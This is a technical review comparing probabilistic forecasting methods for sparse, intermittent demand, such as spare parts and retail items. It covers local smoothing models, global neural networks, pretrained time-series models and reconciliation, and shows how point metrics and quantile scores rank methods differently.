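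Most of the gain in absolute error probably came from sharing the weekly pattern. Without it, the cascade's absolute error was about the same as the benchmark's on the two faster items and higher at every horizon on the slowest. The cascade alone reduced percentage error on the two faster items, but on the slowest it brought no reduction at most horizons. The published gains are much more modest than the "major potential improvements in forecast accuracy" that a later paper from the same line of research, *Reply to Discussions of "Multivariate Dynamic Modeling for Bayesian Forecasting of Business Revenue"* (2023), attributes to the cascade.

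Coverage was close to the intended level over the whole test, but forecasts from two days show how errors can persist. On 20 March 2017, the 50% intervals for the three items contained actual sales on 26 of the 42 item-days that followed. On 25 April, they did so on only 11, and the point forecasts were somewhat too high for all three items. A shop that added up those forecasts would have overestimated its sales for the fortnight. The 90% intervals were closer to their intended coverage, containing actual sales on 40 of the 42 item-days.

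### Later applications and wider tests

The two supermarket studies report results for nine items in total. Two of the six items in the first study exceed the usual ADI cut-off of 1.32, and even the slowest item in the second averaged nearly five baskets a day. Both papers call for tests on many more items. They compare their models only with other versions of the same approach, so they don't show whether the extra complexity improves on a static negative binomial or simpler smoothing models.

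*Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) extends the approach from shops to individual customers. It adds a version for series that mix zeros with continuous amounts, such as money spent.

A much larger application comes from outside retail. Pherwani, Hass and Yanchenko (2024), in *Spatiotemporal Modeling and Forecasting at Scale with Dynamic Generalized Linear Models*, forecast how many people would be in each cell of a map in each 15-minute period. They simulated the movements of 10,909 people over 28 days. On their finest map, 42,002 cells had enough zeros and low enough counts to need a dynamic count mixture model. On a coarser map with 3,938 cells, almost all of which used this model, they compared several horizons:

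| Time ahead | Mean absolute error | Coverage of 80% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.8 | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 4.8 | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| 6 hours | 3.7 | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 3.9 | 69% | 71% | 71% |

The intervals went from too wide 15 minutes ahead to much too narrow one day ahead, but the absolute error stayed about the same and so did not reflect the problem. Beyond the first step, Pherwani and colleagues left out the growing uncertainty about the coefficients and forecast each period separately to save time. They expect simulated paths to improve the intervals. Their result shows the risk of leaving out that uncertainty, but it does not test the 14-day simulation method.

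They also found that when more than 70% of a cell's counts were zero, the model had difficulty predicting when people would appear. More information about each place, such as what people go there to do, might help. In another test, they shifted the daily pattern at random by up to half an hour. Repeating the count from 24 hours earlier then gave a lower absolute error than the models did (3.6 against 3.9), but a higher root mean squared error. With shifts of up to three hours, the models did better on both measures.

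## What do models trained on many series at once add?

The supermarket models in the previous section take a weekly pattern from related items but estimate almost everything else item by item. A global model shares much more, because it is fitted to many series together and learns a single rule for turning an item's recent demand, known as its context, into a forecast. Each item still gets its own forecast because the rule uses that item's context.

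Training on many sparse series at once helps because the combined data include rare events that a single record often lacks. The average RAF part has about eight recorded demands, but the 5,000 parts together have about 42,000. Suppose 100 items all had the example item's distribution and eight recorded demands each. About a third of the records would contain no six-unit demand, but the 800 demands together would include about 100 six-unit demands. A global model could learn from these that items that usually sell one or two units occasionally sell six.

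Damato, Rubattu and colleagues cite work by Montero-Manso and Hyndman showing that global models can be more accurate than local ones even when the series are unrelated. One likely reason is that a global model has fewer parameters to estimate in total. TWEES has seven for each item, or 35,000 for the RAF parts, while a small network can have roughly 10,000 for all the parts.

The drawback is that items with the same context get the same forecast. A network given only the last 36 months of data cannot distinguish a part that has never sold regularly from one that sold every month until three years ago, unless it also receives an identifier for each part. A local model can distinguish them because it uses each part's whole record.

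### How a network produces a count distribution

A neural network summarises the context as a list of numbers, and a distribution head turns this list into the parameters of a distribution. For each parameter, the head computes a weighted sum of the numbers, x. Because x can take any value, the head then converts it to the parameter's permitted range, using ln(1 + eˣ) for a parameter that must be positive and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) for a probability. For example, if the parameter is the probability of demand, x = −0.41 gives a 40% chance. Training adjusts all the weights to give the best total log score over many series and all h periods.

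Networks also need inputs of similar size, so forecasters usually divide each series by its average and multiply the forecasts by the same average. This does not work for count distributions such as the negative binomial, which give probabilities only to whole numbers. If an item's average demand size is 2.125 units, a demand for one unit becomes 0.47.

Damato, Rubattu and colleagues therefore divide only the network's input and rescale the parameters of its output. Their divisor s is the average of the item's non-zero demands. The overall average would work poorly for sparse items because it can be far below one unit, and dividing by it would inflate the few positive values.

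A negative binomial has mean rθ, where θ = (1 − p)/p. The network outputs r and θ for the scaled series, and the head then multiplies θ by s. For the example item, r = 0.57 and θ = 0.71 give a mean of 0.40 on the scaled series. Multiplying θ by s = 2.125 gives a mean of 0.85, a variance of 2.13 and a 60% chance of no demand, as in the negative binomial fitted earlier.

This method stretches the distribution and also changes the chance of zero demand. Suppose customers bought the example item in boxes of ten, so that every demand was ten times as large. The scaled history would be the same, so a network given only that history would output the same r and θ. But s would be 21.25, and the rescaled distribution would have a 21% chance of no demand instead of 60%.

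The other two output distributions avoid this problem. The hurdle-shifted negative binomial has a separate probability of demand, which needs no rescaling. The Tweedie is continuous above zero, so a forecaster can divide demand by s before training and multiply the simulated values by s afterwards without changing the zeros.

### How global models reach period h

DeepAR is a recurrent network that reads demand one period at a time and updates an internal summary after each. From this summary it produces a distribution for the next period, which was negative binomial in the original version. To forecast further ahead, it draws a value from this distribution, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats (autoregressive sampling).

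TiDE, short for Time-series Dense Encoder, produces the distributions for all h periods at once. An encoder compresses the context into a short list of numbers, and a decoder expands that list into a separate set of numbers for each future period. A final stage can add information already known about each period, such as a planned promotion. TiDE consists of feed-forward layers, so its computing time grows only in proportion to the lengths of the context and the horizon.

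Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They normally produce a point forecast, but a distributional version predicts the parameters of a distribution and learns by minimising the same log score as the networks. Each row of its training table contains an item's context and identifier, the dates, and the number of periods ahead, j. Changing j lets one model forecast any period up to h.

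Deep renewal processes, like Croston's method, treat demand sizes and the intervals between demands separately. In a renewal process, the intervals are independent draws from one distribution. Türkmen and colleagues point out that a constant chance of demand in each period is the simplest case, and that other interval distributions can represent clusters of demand or customers who order at regular times. Suppose the interval is three, four or five periods, each equally likely. The chance of demand in the next period is 33% after two empty periods, 50% after three and 100% after four, while Croston's forecast stays the same throughout.

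The "deep" version uses a recurrent network instead of exponential smoothing to let the interval and size distributions change over time. To simulate a path to period h, one draws an interval and a size in turn until the path passes h. Sparse items need few draws because the simulation jumps from one demand to the next. Türkmen and colleagues tested the approach on the Carparts, Auto, RAF, M5 and UCI data and report that it compared favourably with existing methods. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues left it out of their later comparison, so their results do not show how it would do against TiDE.

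### Testing local and global models together

In that comparison, Damato, Rubattu and colleagues tested boosted trees (LightGBM) and six neural networks on 42,174 series from the same five datasets. The networks were DeepAR, TiDE, a plain feed-forward network, DLinear, PatchTST and Autoformer. DLinear applies one linear formula to a moving average of the context and another to the remainder. PatchTST and Autoformer are transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

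Random starting weights can change a network's results, but most studies train each network only once. This study trained each model ten times with each of the three output distributions. Results from Autoformer and LightGBM varied a lot between runs, and both models were slower and less accurate than the simpler networks. LightGBM with a Tweedie head failed numerically on M5.

The table shows how much worse each of the remaining networks was than TiDE, averaged over RMSSE and the scaled quantile scores at 50%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. Negative values mean that TiDE was worse.

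| Network | Output distribution | M5 | UCI | Auto | Carparts | RAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Negative binomial | 0.00 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| DLinear | Negative binomial | −0.01 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| DeepAR | Negative binomial | 0.00 | 0.37 | −0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| PatchTST | Negative binomial | −0.02 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Feed-forward | Tweedie | 0.03 | 0.59 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
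| DLinear | Tweedie | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DeepAR | Tweedie | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| PatchTST | Tweedie | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

TiDE was the best network overall, but its lead was large only on the UCI data, where a lead of 0.4 is about a tenth of a typical score. With a negative binomial head, DLinear matched or slightly outperformed TiDE on the other four datasets. With the hurdle-shifted head, TiDE outperformed the other four networks on every dataset except M5, where the differences were at most 0.03.

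The test put the larger models at some disadvantage. DeepAR and the transformers drew too few sample paths to estimate a 99% quantile reliably. All the networks used default settings, and better tuning might help the larger ones more. LightGBM was tuned over 100 settings, but its software could not rescale the parameters, so it used unscaled series. The results are therefore good evidence that small networks are enough, but weaker evidence that large networks and trees could not do as well.

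The small networks were also faster. On the smaller datasets, the large models took two to ten times as long, except for PatchTST, which was faster than the other large models. The whole study ran on a laptop, so a business would not need special hardware to train TiDE.

### The choice of output distribution

The output distribution mattered most at the 99% level. The next table shows how TiDE's scaled quantile score changed when another distribution replaced the negative binomial. Negative values are improvements.

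| Level | Output distribution | M5 | UCI | Auto | Carparts | RAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Hurdle-shifted | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | Tweedie | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 95% | Hurdle-shifted | −0.03 | 0.21 | −0.32 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 95% | Tweedie | −0.04 | 0.13 | −0.15 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 99% | Hurdle-shifted | −0.09 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| 99% | Tweedie | −0.13 | −0.97 | −0.23 | −0.24 | −0.23 |

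At the 99% level, the Tweedie distribution scored better than the negative binomial on all five datasets, by 9% to 16% of the best local model's score on the same data. With DLinear, the Tweedie was again the best of the three distributions at this level on every dataset. At lower levels the distributions scored similarly, and their ranking varied by dataset.

Damato, Rubattu and colleagues attribute the Tweedie's advantage to its flexible tail. The scaling problem may also have held back the negative binomial, but it cannot fully explain the Tweedie's advantage, because the hurdle-shifted version keeps its probability of zero when rescaled and still gained less than the Tweedie on four of the five datasets.

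### How far ahead of local models?

The local models set a demanding standard, especially TweedieGP. These are their scaled scores at the 90% level:

| Dataset | Historical quantiles | iETS | Score-driven negative binomial | TweedieGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 1.54 | 1.31 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| UCI | 3.20 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.18 |
| Auto | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.51 | 1.42 |
| Carparts | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
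| RAF | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.15 |

On the two sparsest datasets, UCI and RAF, elaborate local models barely improved on historical quantiles, and sometimes did worse.

The global models generally did better than the local ones at the 80%, 90% and 95% quantile levels. TiDE beat the local models on every measure on M5, and both TiDE and DLinear beat them at every quantile level on Carparts. At the 99% level, TweedieGP nearly matched the global models, but it took about ten times as long to run as TiDE or DLinear.

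On the RAF parts, however, historical quantiles had a lower RMSSE and better scores at the 80% and 90% levels than TiDE and DLinear. Local methods also had a lower RMSSE than DLinear on three of the five datasets. The advantage of global models is therefore mainly in the upper quantiles, and it is least certain for the sparsest parts, where training on many series should help most. One possible reason is that the RAF parts have large demand spikes that recent demand does little to predict.

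The study gave the small networks only past sales, which may also be unfair to trees, because retailers often use boosted trees with prices, promotions and other features. Hobor et al. (2026), in *Comparative analysis of modern machine learning models*, found that tree models fitted to separate parts of a retailer's data consistently beat global neural networks. Their data included prices, promotions and inventory changes. The best model may therefore depend on how much a forecaster knows about each item besides its sales.

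For spare parts, which rarely have promotions, the evidence on tree models is mixed. Kislinskii and Hameed tested point forecasts for the RAF parts, using features built from dates and past demand. At a 12-month horizon, the tree model CatBoost had a mean absolute error of 1.93, compared with 2.29 for IMAPA, which combines forecasts made with several block lengths. But CatBoost's RMSSE was higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.60. XGBoost, another tree model, had the highest RMSSE at every horizon.

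They then used CatBoost to predict whether demand would occur and IMAPA to predict its size. Compared with IMAPA alone, the combination reduced RMSSE by 10% and absolute error by 25% at three months. At 12 months, the reductions were 1% and 19%. Some of the fall in absolute error may come from forecasting zero more often.

### Pretrained models

Users of a global model still need a collection of series to train it on. Developers of pretrained models, also called foundation models, train a large network once on a huge collection of series, and users then apply it to new series without further training.

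Google Research's *TimesFM-3* describes a model of the same name with 330 million parameters, trained on more than a trillion time points, some of them synthetic. According to *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026), it divides a series into patches of 32 periods and forecasts the whole horizon in one pass. For each future period, the model gives nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and uses the median as its point forecast.

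Chronos and Moirai produce distributions differently. The first Chronos models scale each series and round its values to a fixed set of categories, then learn to predict the next category as a language model predicts the next word. Chronos-2 can also use related series and covariates such as prices, as *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) explains. The original Moirai draws samples from a mixture of several distribution types, according to *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025). Its successors include Moirai-MoE, which sends different parts of a series to specialised subnetworks, and *Moirai 2.0* (2025).

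TimesFM-3 forecasts nine quantiles, the highest being the 90% quantile, which seriously limits its use for stock planning. The example item's true 90% quantile is 2 units, so even a perfect forecast would not show that the item needs 6 units to meet a 99% target. For a part with demand in fewer than one month in ten, all nine true quantiles are zero. A planner would have to guess the upper tail or take it from another model.

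Testing pretrained models is difficult because they may have trained on the test data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which only about 6% of 401 evaluation datasets were absent from the training data of all 22 pretrained models. They therefore simulated new series. In their 800 intermittent series, demand occurred in 30% of periods and averaged five units in those periods. When forecasting 12 periods ahead, TimesFM-3 did no better than simple benchmarks built from each item's history.

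This result is limited evidence against pretrained models. Demand in the simulation was independent from one period to the next and its distribution never changed, so past frequencies were the right kind of forecast. A pretrained model could have improved on them only by making up for short records. The test also provides little information about upper quantiles, because it scored the same nine levels, and the true quantile is zero at seven of them.

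Real data contain more patterns for a model to find, such as weekly ones. In *When, Not How Much*, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) used five datasets, including M5 and Favorita sales, to test whether 12 pretrained models could identify which of the next 64 days or hours were most likely to have any activity. They ranked the periods by point forecast and scored the ranking from 0 for a random order to 1 for a perfect one.

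The pretrained models were compared with a simple reference, such as the item's average pattern by day of the week. On M5, the reference scored 0.043, the best pretrained model scored 0.056, and the typical one scored slightly below the reference. No model gained more than 0.031 over the reference on any dataset. Croston's method and TSB would have scored zero, because they forecast the same amount for every period.

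One cause is that seven of the 12 models output the median, which is zero whether the chance of a sale that day is 1% or 49%. Averaging each model's quantiles instead raised the largest gain from 0.031 to 0.057.

Schoess and von Wangenheim also trained simple linear classifiers on the internal values of six of the networks, using records of which periods had activity. The classifiers ranked the periods better than the model's own point forecast in 29 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, so the networks contain useful information about timing that their point forecasts leave out. But boosted trees trained directly on past sales did almost as well as the best classifiers on M5, and slightly better on Favorita. A retailer with enough data may not need a pretrained network for this purpose.

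Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, compared 38 methods on 3,828 spare parts from an industrial contract and 500 RAF spare parts. They scored forecasts of total demand over six months, dividing each part's absolute error by the absolute error of a three-month average forecast in the same test period.

| Method | Industrial parts | RAF parts |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 2.01 |
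| Chronos-Bolt, small | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| TimesFM | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Boosted trees for quantiles | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Moirai | 3.32 | 14.18 |
| Croston | 3.38 | 8.06 |

Chronos-Bolt, a fast version of Chronos, and TimesFM were among the most accurate methods on both datasets, while Moirai was among the least accurate. But in a sample of 500 industrial parts, TimesFM underestimated demand over 12 months by 8.3 units per part and the smallest Chronos-Bolt model underestimated it by 7.1, while Moirai overestimated it by 8.8.

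Adding up medians would produce underestimates like these. For the example item, it would give a five-day total of zero instead of 4.25 units. Absolute error rewards such underestimates to some extent, so good scores here do not show that the models forecast the distribution of lead-time demand accurately. Chin and colleagues removed nearly all of Chronos-2's downward bias by changing how it normalises sparse series, which suggests that the bias also arises partly because these models were designed for smoother data.

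Most standard tests would not reveal such problems. Schoess and von Wangenheim found that only 24% of the forecast windows in GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark, were at least 40% zeros. In BOOM, another benchmark, the share was 1.6%. None of the three studies of sparse series scored quantiles above 90%. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues left pretrained models for future research. The case for using pretrained models to set a 99% stock level therefore still depends on their performance elsewhere.

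### Making item forecasts agree with totals

Global models share information across series during training, while reconciliation does so afterwards by adjusting separate forecasts for items and their totals until they agree. For example, a shop may forecast each product with an intermittent-demand model and total sales with a model for smooth series. The total often shows a weekly pattern or a trend that is invisible in a single product, but the product forecasts will rarely add up to the forecast for the total.

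Forecast distributions for products and their total agree only if the product sales add up to the total in every possible outcome. Suppose two products each have a 40% chance of selling one unit tomorrow and otherwise sell none. If their sales are independent, the product forecasts imply the distribution of total sales in the first row of the table. A separate forecast of the total that accounts for a busy Saturday gives the second row.

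| Total sales | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the product forecasts | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Separate forecast of the total | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Reconciled forecast | 20% | 67% | 13% |

One algorithm, BUIS, simulates sales of the products and weights each simulated outcome by the probability that the separate forecast assigns to its total. In the example, this means multiplying the first two rows and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The expected total rises from 0.80 to 0.93, and each product's chance of a sale rises from 40% to 47%.

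The reconciled probability of selling two units is lower than in either original forecast. The method treats the two forecasts as independent evidence, so the combined distribution is narrower than either one. But both forecasts come from the same sales records, so the combined distribution may be too narrow.

Damato, Zambon and colleagues tried reconciliation on the Pasta data, which have 118 products, four brands and a grand total. They used TWEES for the products and ETS, a family of exponential smoothing models for smooth series, for the brands and the total. They reconciled these forecasts with BUIS and two related algorithms, MixCond and TDcond. For comparison, they also used ETS for every series and reconciled the results with MinT, a standard method that assumes bell curves. These are the average scores over all 123 series for forecasts up to 28 days ahead, where lower is better:

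| Forecast | RMSSE | 50% | 75% | 83.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWEES and ETS, unreconciled | 0.741 | 0.421 | 0.433 | 0.380 | 0.138 | 0.052 |
| With BUIS | 0.733 | 0.413 | 0.419 | 0.367 | 0.139 | 0.057 |
| With MixCond | 0.735 | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.368 | 0.142 | 0.060 |
| With TDcond | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.442 | 0.396 | 0.159 | 0.058 |
| ETS only, unreconciled | 0.803 | 0.510 | 0.568 | 0.492 | 0.159 | 0.060 |
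| ETS only, with MinT | 0.799 | 0.510 | 0.572 | 0.494 | 0.158 | 0.058 |

BUIS improved RMSSE by 1% and the 75% and 83.5% quantile scores by about 3%, but made the 99.5% score about 10% worse. The narrowing seen in the two-product example may explain the worse 99.5% score. Using TWEES instead of ETS for the products helped much more, reducing the 75% score by 24% before any reconciliation. Reconciling with MinT did not correct the errors caused by the unsuitable bell curves.

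The Pasta data are also a fairly easy case, since only 24% of their daily values are zero. Sparser products might gain more from the information in the totals, but this experiment does not test that. On these data, BUIS would help a planner who needed consistent forecasts for products and brands, but one who only needed a 99.5% stock level would do better with unreconciled forecasts.

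## Do point metrics and distributional scores pick the same methods?

Many comparisons of forecasting methods report only point-forecast metrics. A planner who needs a 99% stock level can rely on these comparisons only if methods with accurate means also tend to have accurate upper quantiles. The September 2026 benchmark by Damato, Zambon and colleagues scores the same forecasts with both point metrics and quantile scores. In its results, RMSSE agrees fairly well with quantile scores up to the 83.5% level on most datasets, but it agrees poorly with the score at the 99.5% level.

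### Eleven methods on four datasets

The benchmark accompanies the *fable.intermittent* package and covers the Auto, Pasta, RAF and TinyM5 data. All eleven methods are local. The seven familiar ones are TWEES, exponential smoothing with a negative binomial or a hurdle-shifted Poisson distribution, the Markov and interval bootstraps, the empirical distribution, and the static distribution chosen from five candidates. Two others are Bayesian models from 1989 that update a Poisson or negative binomial distribution after every period. The last two are ARMA models that forecast from recent demand and recent forecast errors. Both assume a normal distribution and replace negative values with zero, and one adds a Markov chain to model whether demand occurs.

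Each method forecast the last two test periods of every series. These were 6 months long for Auto, 12 months for RAF and 28 days for Pasta and TinyM5. All methods ran with default settings, and those that needed sample paths drew 100,000. RMSSE scored the mean of each forecast distribution, and scaled quantile scores assessed five of its quantiles.

The table gives the rank correlation between RMSSE and each quantile score across the eleven methods, calculated from the published averages. A value of 1 means both measures rank the methods identically, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and a negative value means they tend to be opposite.

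| Dataset | 50% | 75% | 83.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Pasta | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| TinyM5 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.11 | −0.46 |
| RAF | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

With only eleven methods, a correlation below about 0.6 could easily be due to chance. Still, agreement falls sharply above the 83.5% level on the first three datasets. The RAF data have a different pattern because so many of their values are zero.

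### Ties at zero on the air force parts

These are the RAF scores of six of the methods, where lower is better. The last row shows the score calculated for a forecast of zero at every level.

| Method | RMSSE | 50% | 75% | 83.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWEES | 0.702 | 0.316 | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.406 | 0.221 |
| Empirical distribution | 0.703 | 0.316 | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
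| Smoothing, hurdle-shifted Poisson | 0.703 | 0.316 | 0.475 | 0.539 | 0.396 | 0.241 |
| ARMA with Markov chain | 0.703 | 0.536 | 0.798 | 0.749 | 0.429 | 0.309 |
| Markov bootstrap | 0.722 | 0.316 | 0.475 | 0.533 | 0.415 | 0.209 |
| Interval bootstrap | 0.741 | 0.317 | 0.510 | 0.592 | 0.492 | 0.364 |
| Always zero | – | 0.316 | 0.474 | 0.528 | 0.616 | 0.629 |

Seven of the eleven methods tied at 0.316 on the median score, which ranks methods in the same order as MASE. They tied because 90% of the values are zero, so their median forecasts are mostly zero too. For a forecast of zero, the quantile score at level τ is τ times demand. Always forecasting zero would therefore score 0.316 at the 50% level and 0.474 at the 75% level, as five of the methods did. At the 83.5% level, it would have done slightly better than every method. The methods improved on it only at the two highest levels, by up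 to 36% and 67%.

MASE therefore cannot separate good methods from mediocre ones on these parts. Türkmen and colleagues had the same problem when they tested renewal processes, because a forecast of zero often had a better MASE than any method. They reported other metrics instead, although one of these, sMAPE, favors zero forecasts even more strongly.

The ARMA model with a Markov chain was joint second on RMSSE but ranked between eighth and tenth on every quantile score. Suppose a part sells one unit in 10% of months and none in the rest, so its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.3. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation has the best possible RMSSE, but its median is 0.1 instead of 0, which raises the mean absolute error by 80%, from 0.10 to 0.18. This increase is close to the 70% gap in the table.

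For this part, rounding the bell curve's quantiles to the nearest whole number would make all five correct. Some of the ARMA model's poor scores may therefore come from comparing fractional forecasts with whole-number demand, a mismatch that is easy to fix. Rounding would not help with parts that have occasional large orders, because the bell curve's tail is too short to cover them.

### Accurate means with inaccurate tails

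On the Auto data, the empirical distribution and the fitted static distribution tied for the best RMSSE, 0.838, because the mean of each is roughly the item's historical average. But the empirical distribution's 99.5% score was 0.100, the worst of all eleven methods, while the fitted static distribution's was 0.052. With only 12 or 18 months of history, the empirical distribution's 99.5% quantile is the largest demand on record.

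On Auto, the other ARMA model did badly on RMSSE but beat the empirical distribution on the 99.5% score, with a score a third lower. Its RMSSE was 1.611, almost twice that of most methods, possibly because it estimates seasonal factors from at most 18 months of data.

On TinyM5, the interval bootstrap was tenth on RMSSE and first at the two highest levels:

| Method | RMSSE | 50% | 83.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
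|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWEES | 0.830 | 0.570 | 0.609 | 0.239 | 0.084 |
| Smoothing, negative binomial | 0.835 | 0.575 | 0.617 | 0.264 | 0.101 |
| Bayesian negative binomial | 0.841 | 0.568 | 0.613 | 0.289 | 0.143 |
| Empirical distribution | 0.899 | 0.631 | 0.716 | 0.276 | 0.078 |
| Interval bootstrap | 0.904 | 0.605 | 0.646 | 0.235 | 0.071 |

These series cover more than five years of daily sales, so the bootstrap can draw on many past demands, including rare large ones. But it gives old sales the same weight as recent ones, so its mean is probably out of date. On the RAF parts, which have about eight demands each, the bootstrap ranked last on RMSSE and also did badly at the upper levels.

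The Markov bootstrap ranked tenth on RMSSE for the RAF parts but first at the 99.5% level. Both results may come from jittering, which pushes the mean too high but also helps cover unexpected spikes.

### Disagreement between quantile levels, and chance

A method that scores well at one quantile level may score poorly at another. On Pasta, smoothing with a hurdle-shifted Poisson distribution ranked first at the 83.5% level and last at the 99.5% level. Damato, Zambon and colleagues attribute its weakness at the highest levels to the Poisson's short tail and the small number of non-zero demands available to fit it. On Auto and TinyM5, the rankings at 83.5% and 99.5% were practically unrelated, with rank correlations of 0.07 and 0.05, so a planner with a 99.5% target learns very little from a score at 83.5%.

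Chance strongly affects results at the highest quantiles. Demand exceeds a correct 99.5% quantile at most once in 200 periods on average. The two Pasta tests contain 6,608 daily sales figures, so only about 33 of them should be above that quantile, compared with about 78 for TinyM5 and 600 for RAF. The interval bootstrap's first place on TinyM5 therefore depends heavily on a few dozen busy days, some of which may have had a common cause, such as a holiday.

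Simulation adds noise to point forecasts as well. If the forecast distribution is correct, replacing its exact mean with the average of M sample paths multiplies the expected squared error by 1 + 1/M. The increase is negligible with 100,000 paths, but with 200, the number that Damato, Rubattu and colleagues drew from large networks, RMSSE rises by about 0.25%, or almost 0.002 on the RAF data. The six best methods on RAF are only 0.002 apart, so this noise could change their order.

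### Methods that did well on most measures

Despite these disagreements, two smoothing models did well almost everywhere. TWEES ranked in the top five in 23 of the benchmark's 24 rankings (six for each dataset), and smoothing with a negative binomial distribution did so in 22. TWEES was also in the top three on RMSSE and at the 83.5% level on every dataset. On TinyM5, neither model was statistically distinguishable from the best method on any measure.

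The people who ran the benchmark also developed TWEES, so its results call for some caution. But smoothing with a negative binomial distribution, an older method from Snyder and colleagues, did nearly as well, so favourable treatment of a new model is unlikely to explain the good results. Both models let the mean change over time and have a fairly long upper tail, so they avoid the two most common weaknesses of the other methods.

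Static forecasts scored at or near the best on RMSSE and at the lower quantile levels when histories were short or very sparse. On Auto, the fitted static distribution ranked first or tied for first on RMSSE and at the 50%, 75% and 83.5% levels. On RAF, the empirical distribution was within 0.001 of the best score on the same four measures. On TinyM5, which has much longer histories, both static forecasts ranked between eighth and tenth on these measures.

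### The two tracks of the M5 competition

The M5 competition also used both kinds of measure, in separate tracks. Teams in the accuracy track submitted point forecasts for the next 28 days, which Makridakis and colleagues scored with RMSSE because absolute error would have favoured forecasts close to zero. Teams in the uncertainty track forecast nine quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%, for the same 28 days (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, *The M5 uncertainty competition*, 2021). The organisers divided each quantile score by the series' mean absolute change between days. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) gives the formula.

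Both tracks covered 42,840 series at 12 levels of detail, from one product in one shop up to Walmart's total sales. Within each level, series with higher dollar sales counted for more, and the 12 levels counted equally. Individual products in individual shops made up 71% of the series but only a twelfth of the final score.

The overall results are therefore a poor guide to how well methods forecast intermittent demand. A student won the accuracy track by averaging boosted-tree models trained with a Tweedie loss, with an overall error 22.4% lower than the best benchmark's. But for single products in single shops, the student ranked only 11th among the 50 best teams, and the runner-up ranked 48th. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry in the uncertainty track that came sixth of 909 overall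 but first for single products in single shops.

The next table shows how much the best entry in each track improved on three benchmarks at that most detailed level. The accuracy figures are calculated from scores and percentage comparisons in the organisers' paper.

| Benchmark | Accuracy track, RMSSE | Uncertainty track, quantile score |
|---|---|---|
| Same weekday last week | 26% | 27% |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 6% | 14% |
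| Smoothing model chosen for each series | 4% | 12% |

The 50 best teams improved on the best benchmark's point accuracy by an average of 40% for Walmart's total sales but only 3% for individual products. Errors for individual products also grew with the horizon, while errors for most higher levels of aggregation stayed roughly constant over the 28 days.

The gains in the two tracks are not directly comparable because RMSSE includes a square root. A 4% lower RMSSE means a squared error about 8% lower, which is closer to the 12% gain in the uncertainty track.

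Some of that 12% probably came from a better distribution rather than a better mean. The benchmarks used normal distributions for their quantiles. The model by de Rezende and colleagues also uses exponential smoothing, but with a negative binomial distribution and 10,000 simulated sample paths for each series. It multiplies the smoothed level by factors for the weekday, the date and special events, estimated from the whole department's sales in each shop. These factors should also improve the mean, so the published results do not separate the two effects.

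Other work on the same data also suggests that the distribution mattered. Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, found many zeros and much more variation than a Poisson distribution allows, and criticised most popular methods, including boosted trees, for not dealing with them. According to de Rezende and colleagues, Ziel's tests favoured the negative binomial over six other distributions for single products in single shops.

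At this level of detail, a smoothing model won the uncertainty track, while a combination of 43 neural networks shared first place in the accuracy track. This is weak evidence that the two measures rank different methods first, because different teams entered and each could tune its forecasts to its own track's score. The *fable.intermittent* benchmark is better evidence, although its methods are simpler and its sample of M5 is small.

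The M5 rankings are also somewhat unstable. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, found the competition's evaluation less reliable than other measures, mainly because of how it aggregates series into levels and scales errors. Weighting by price made every measure they tested less stable. A difference of a few places between teams may therefore mean little.

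### Disagreement between scores for whole distributions

The ranking of methods also depends on which distributional score is used. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) converted the quantile forecasts of the 50 best uncertainty teams into full distributions and rescored them. The log score favoured teams with wider distributions, while the CRPS favoured teams with narrower ones.

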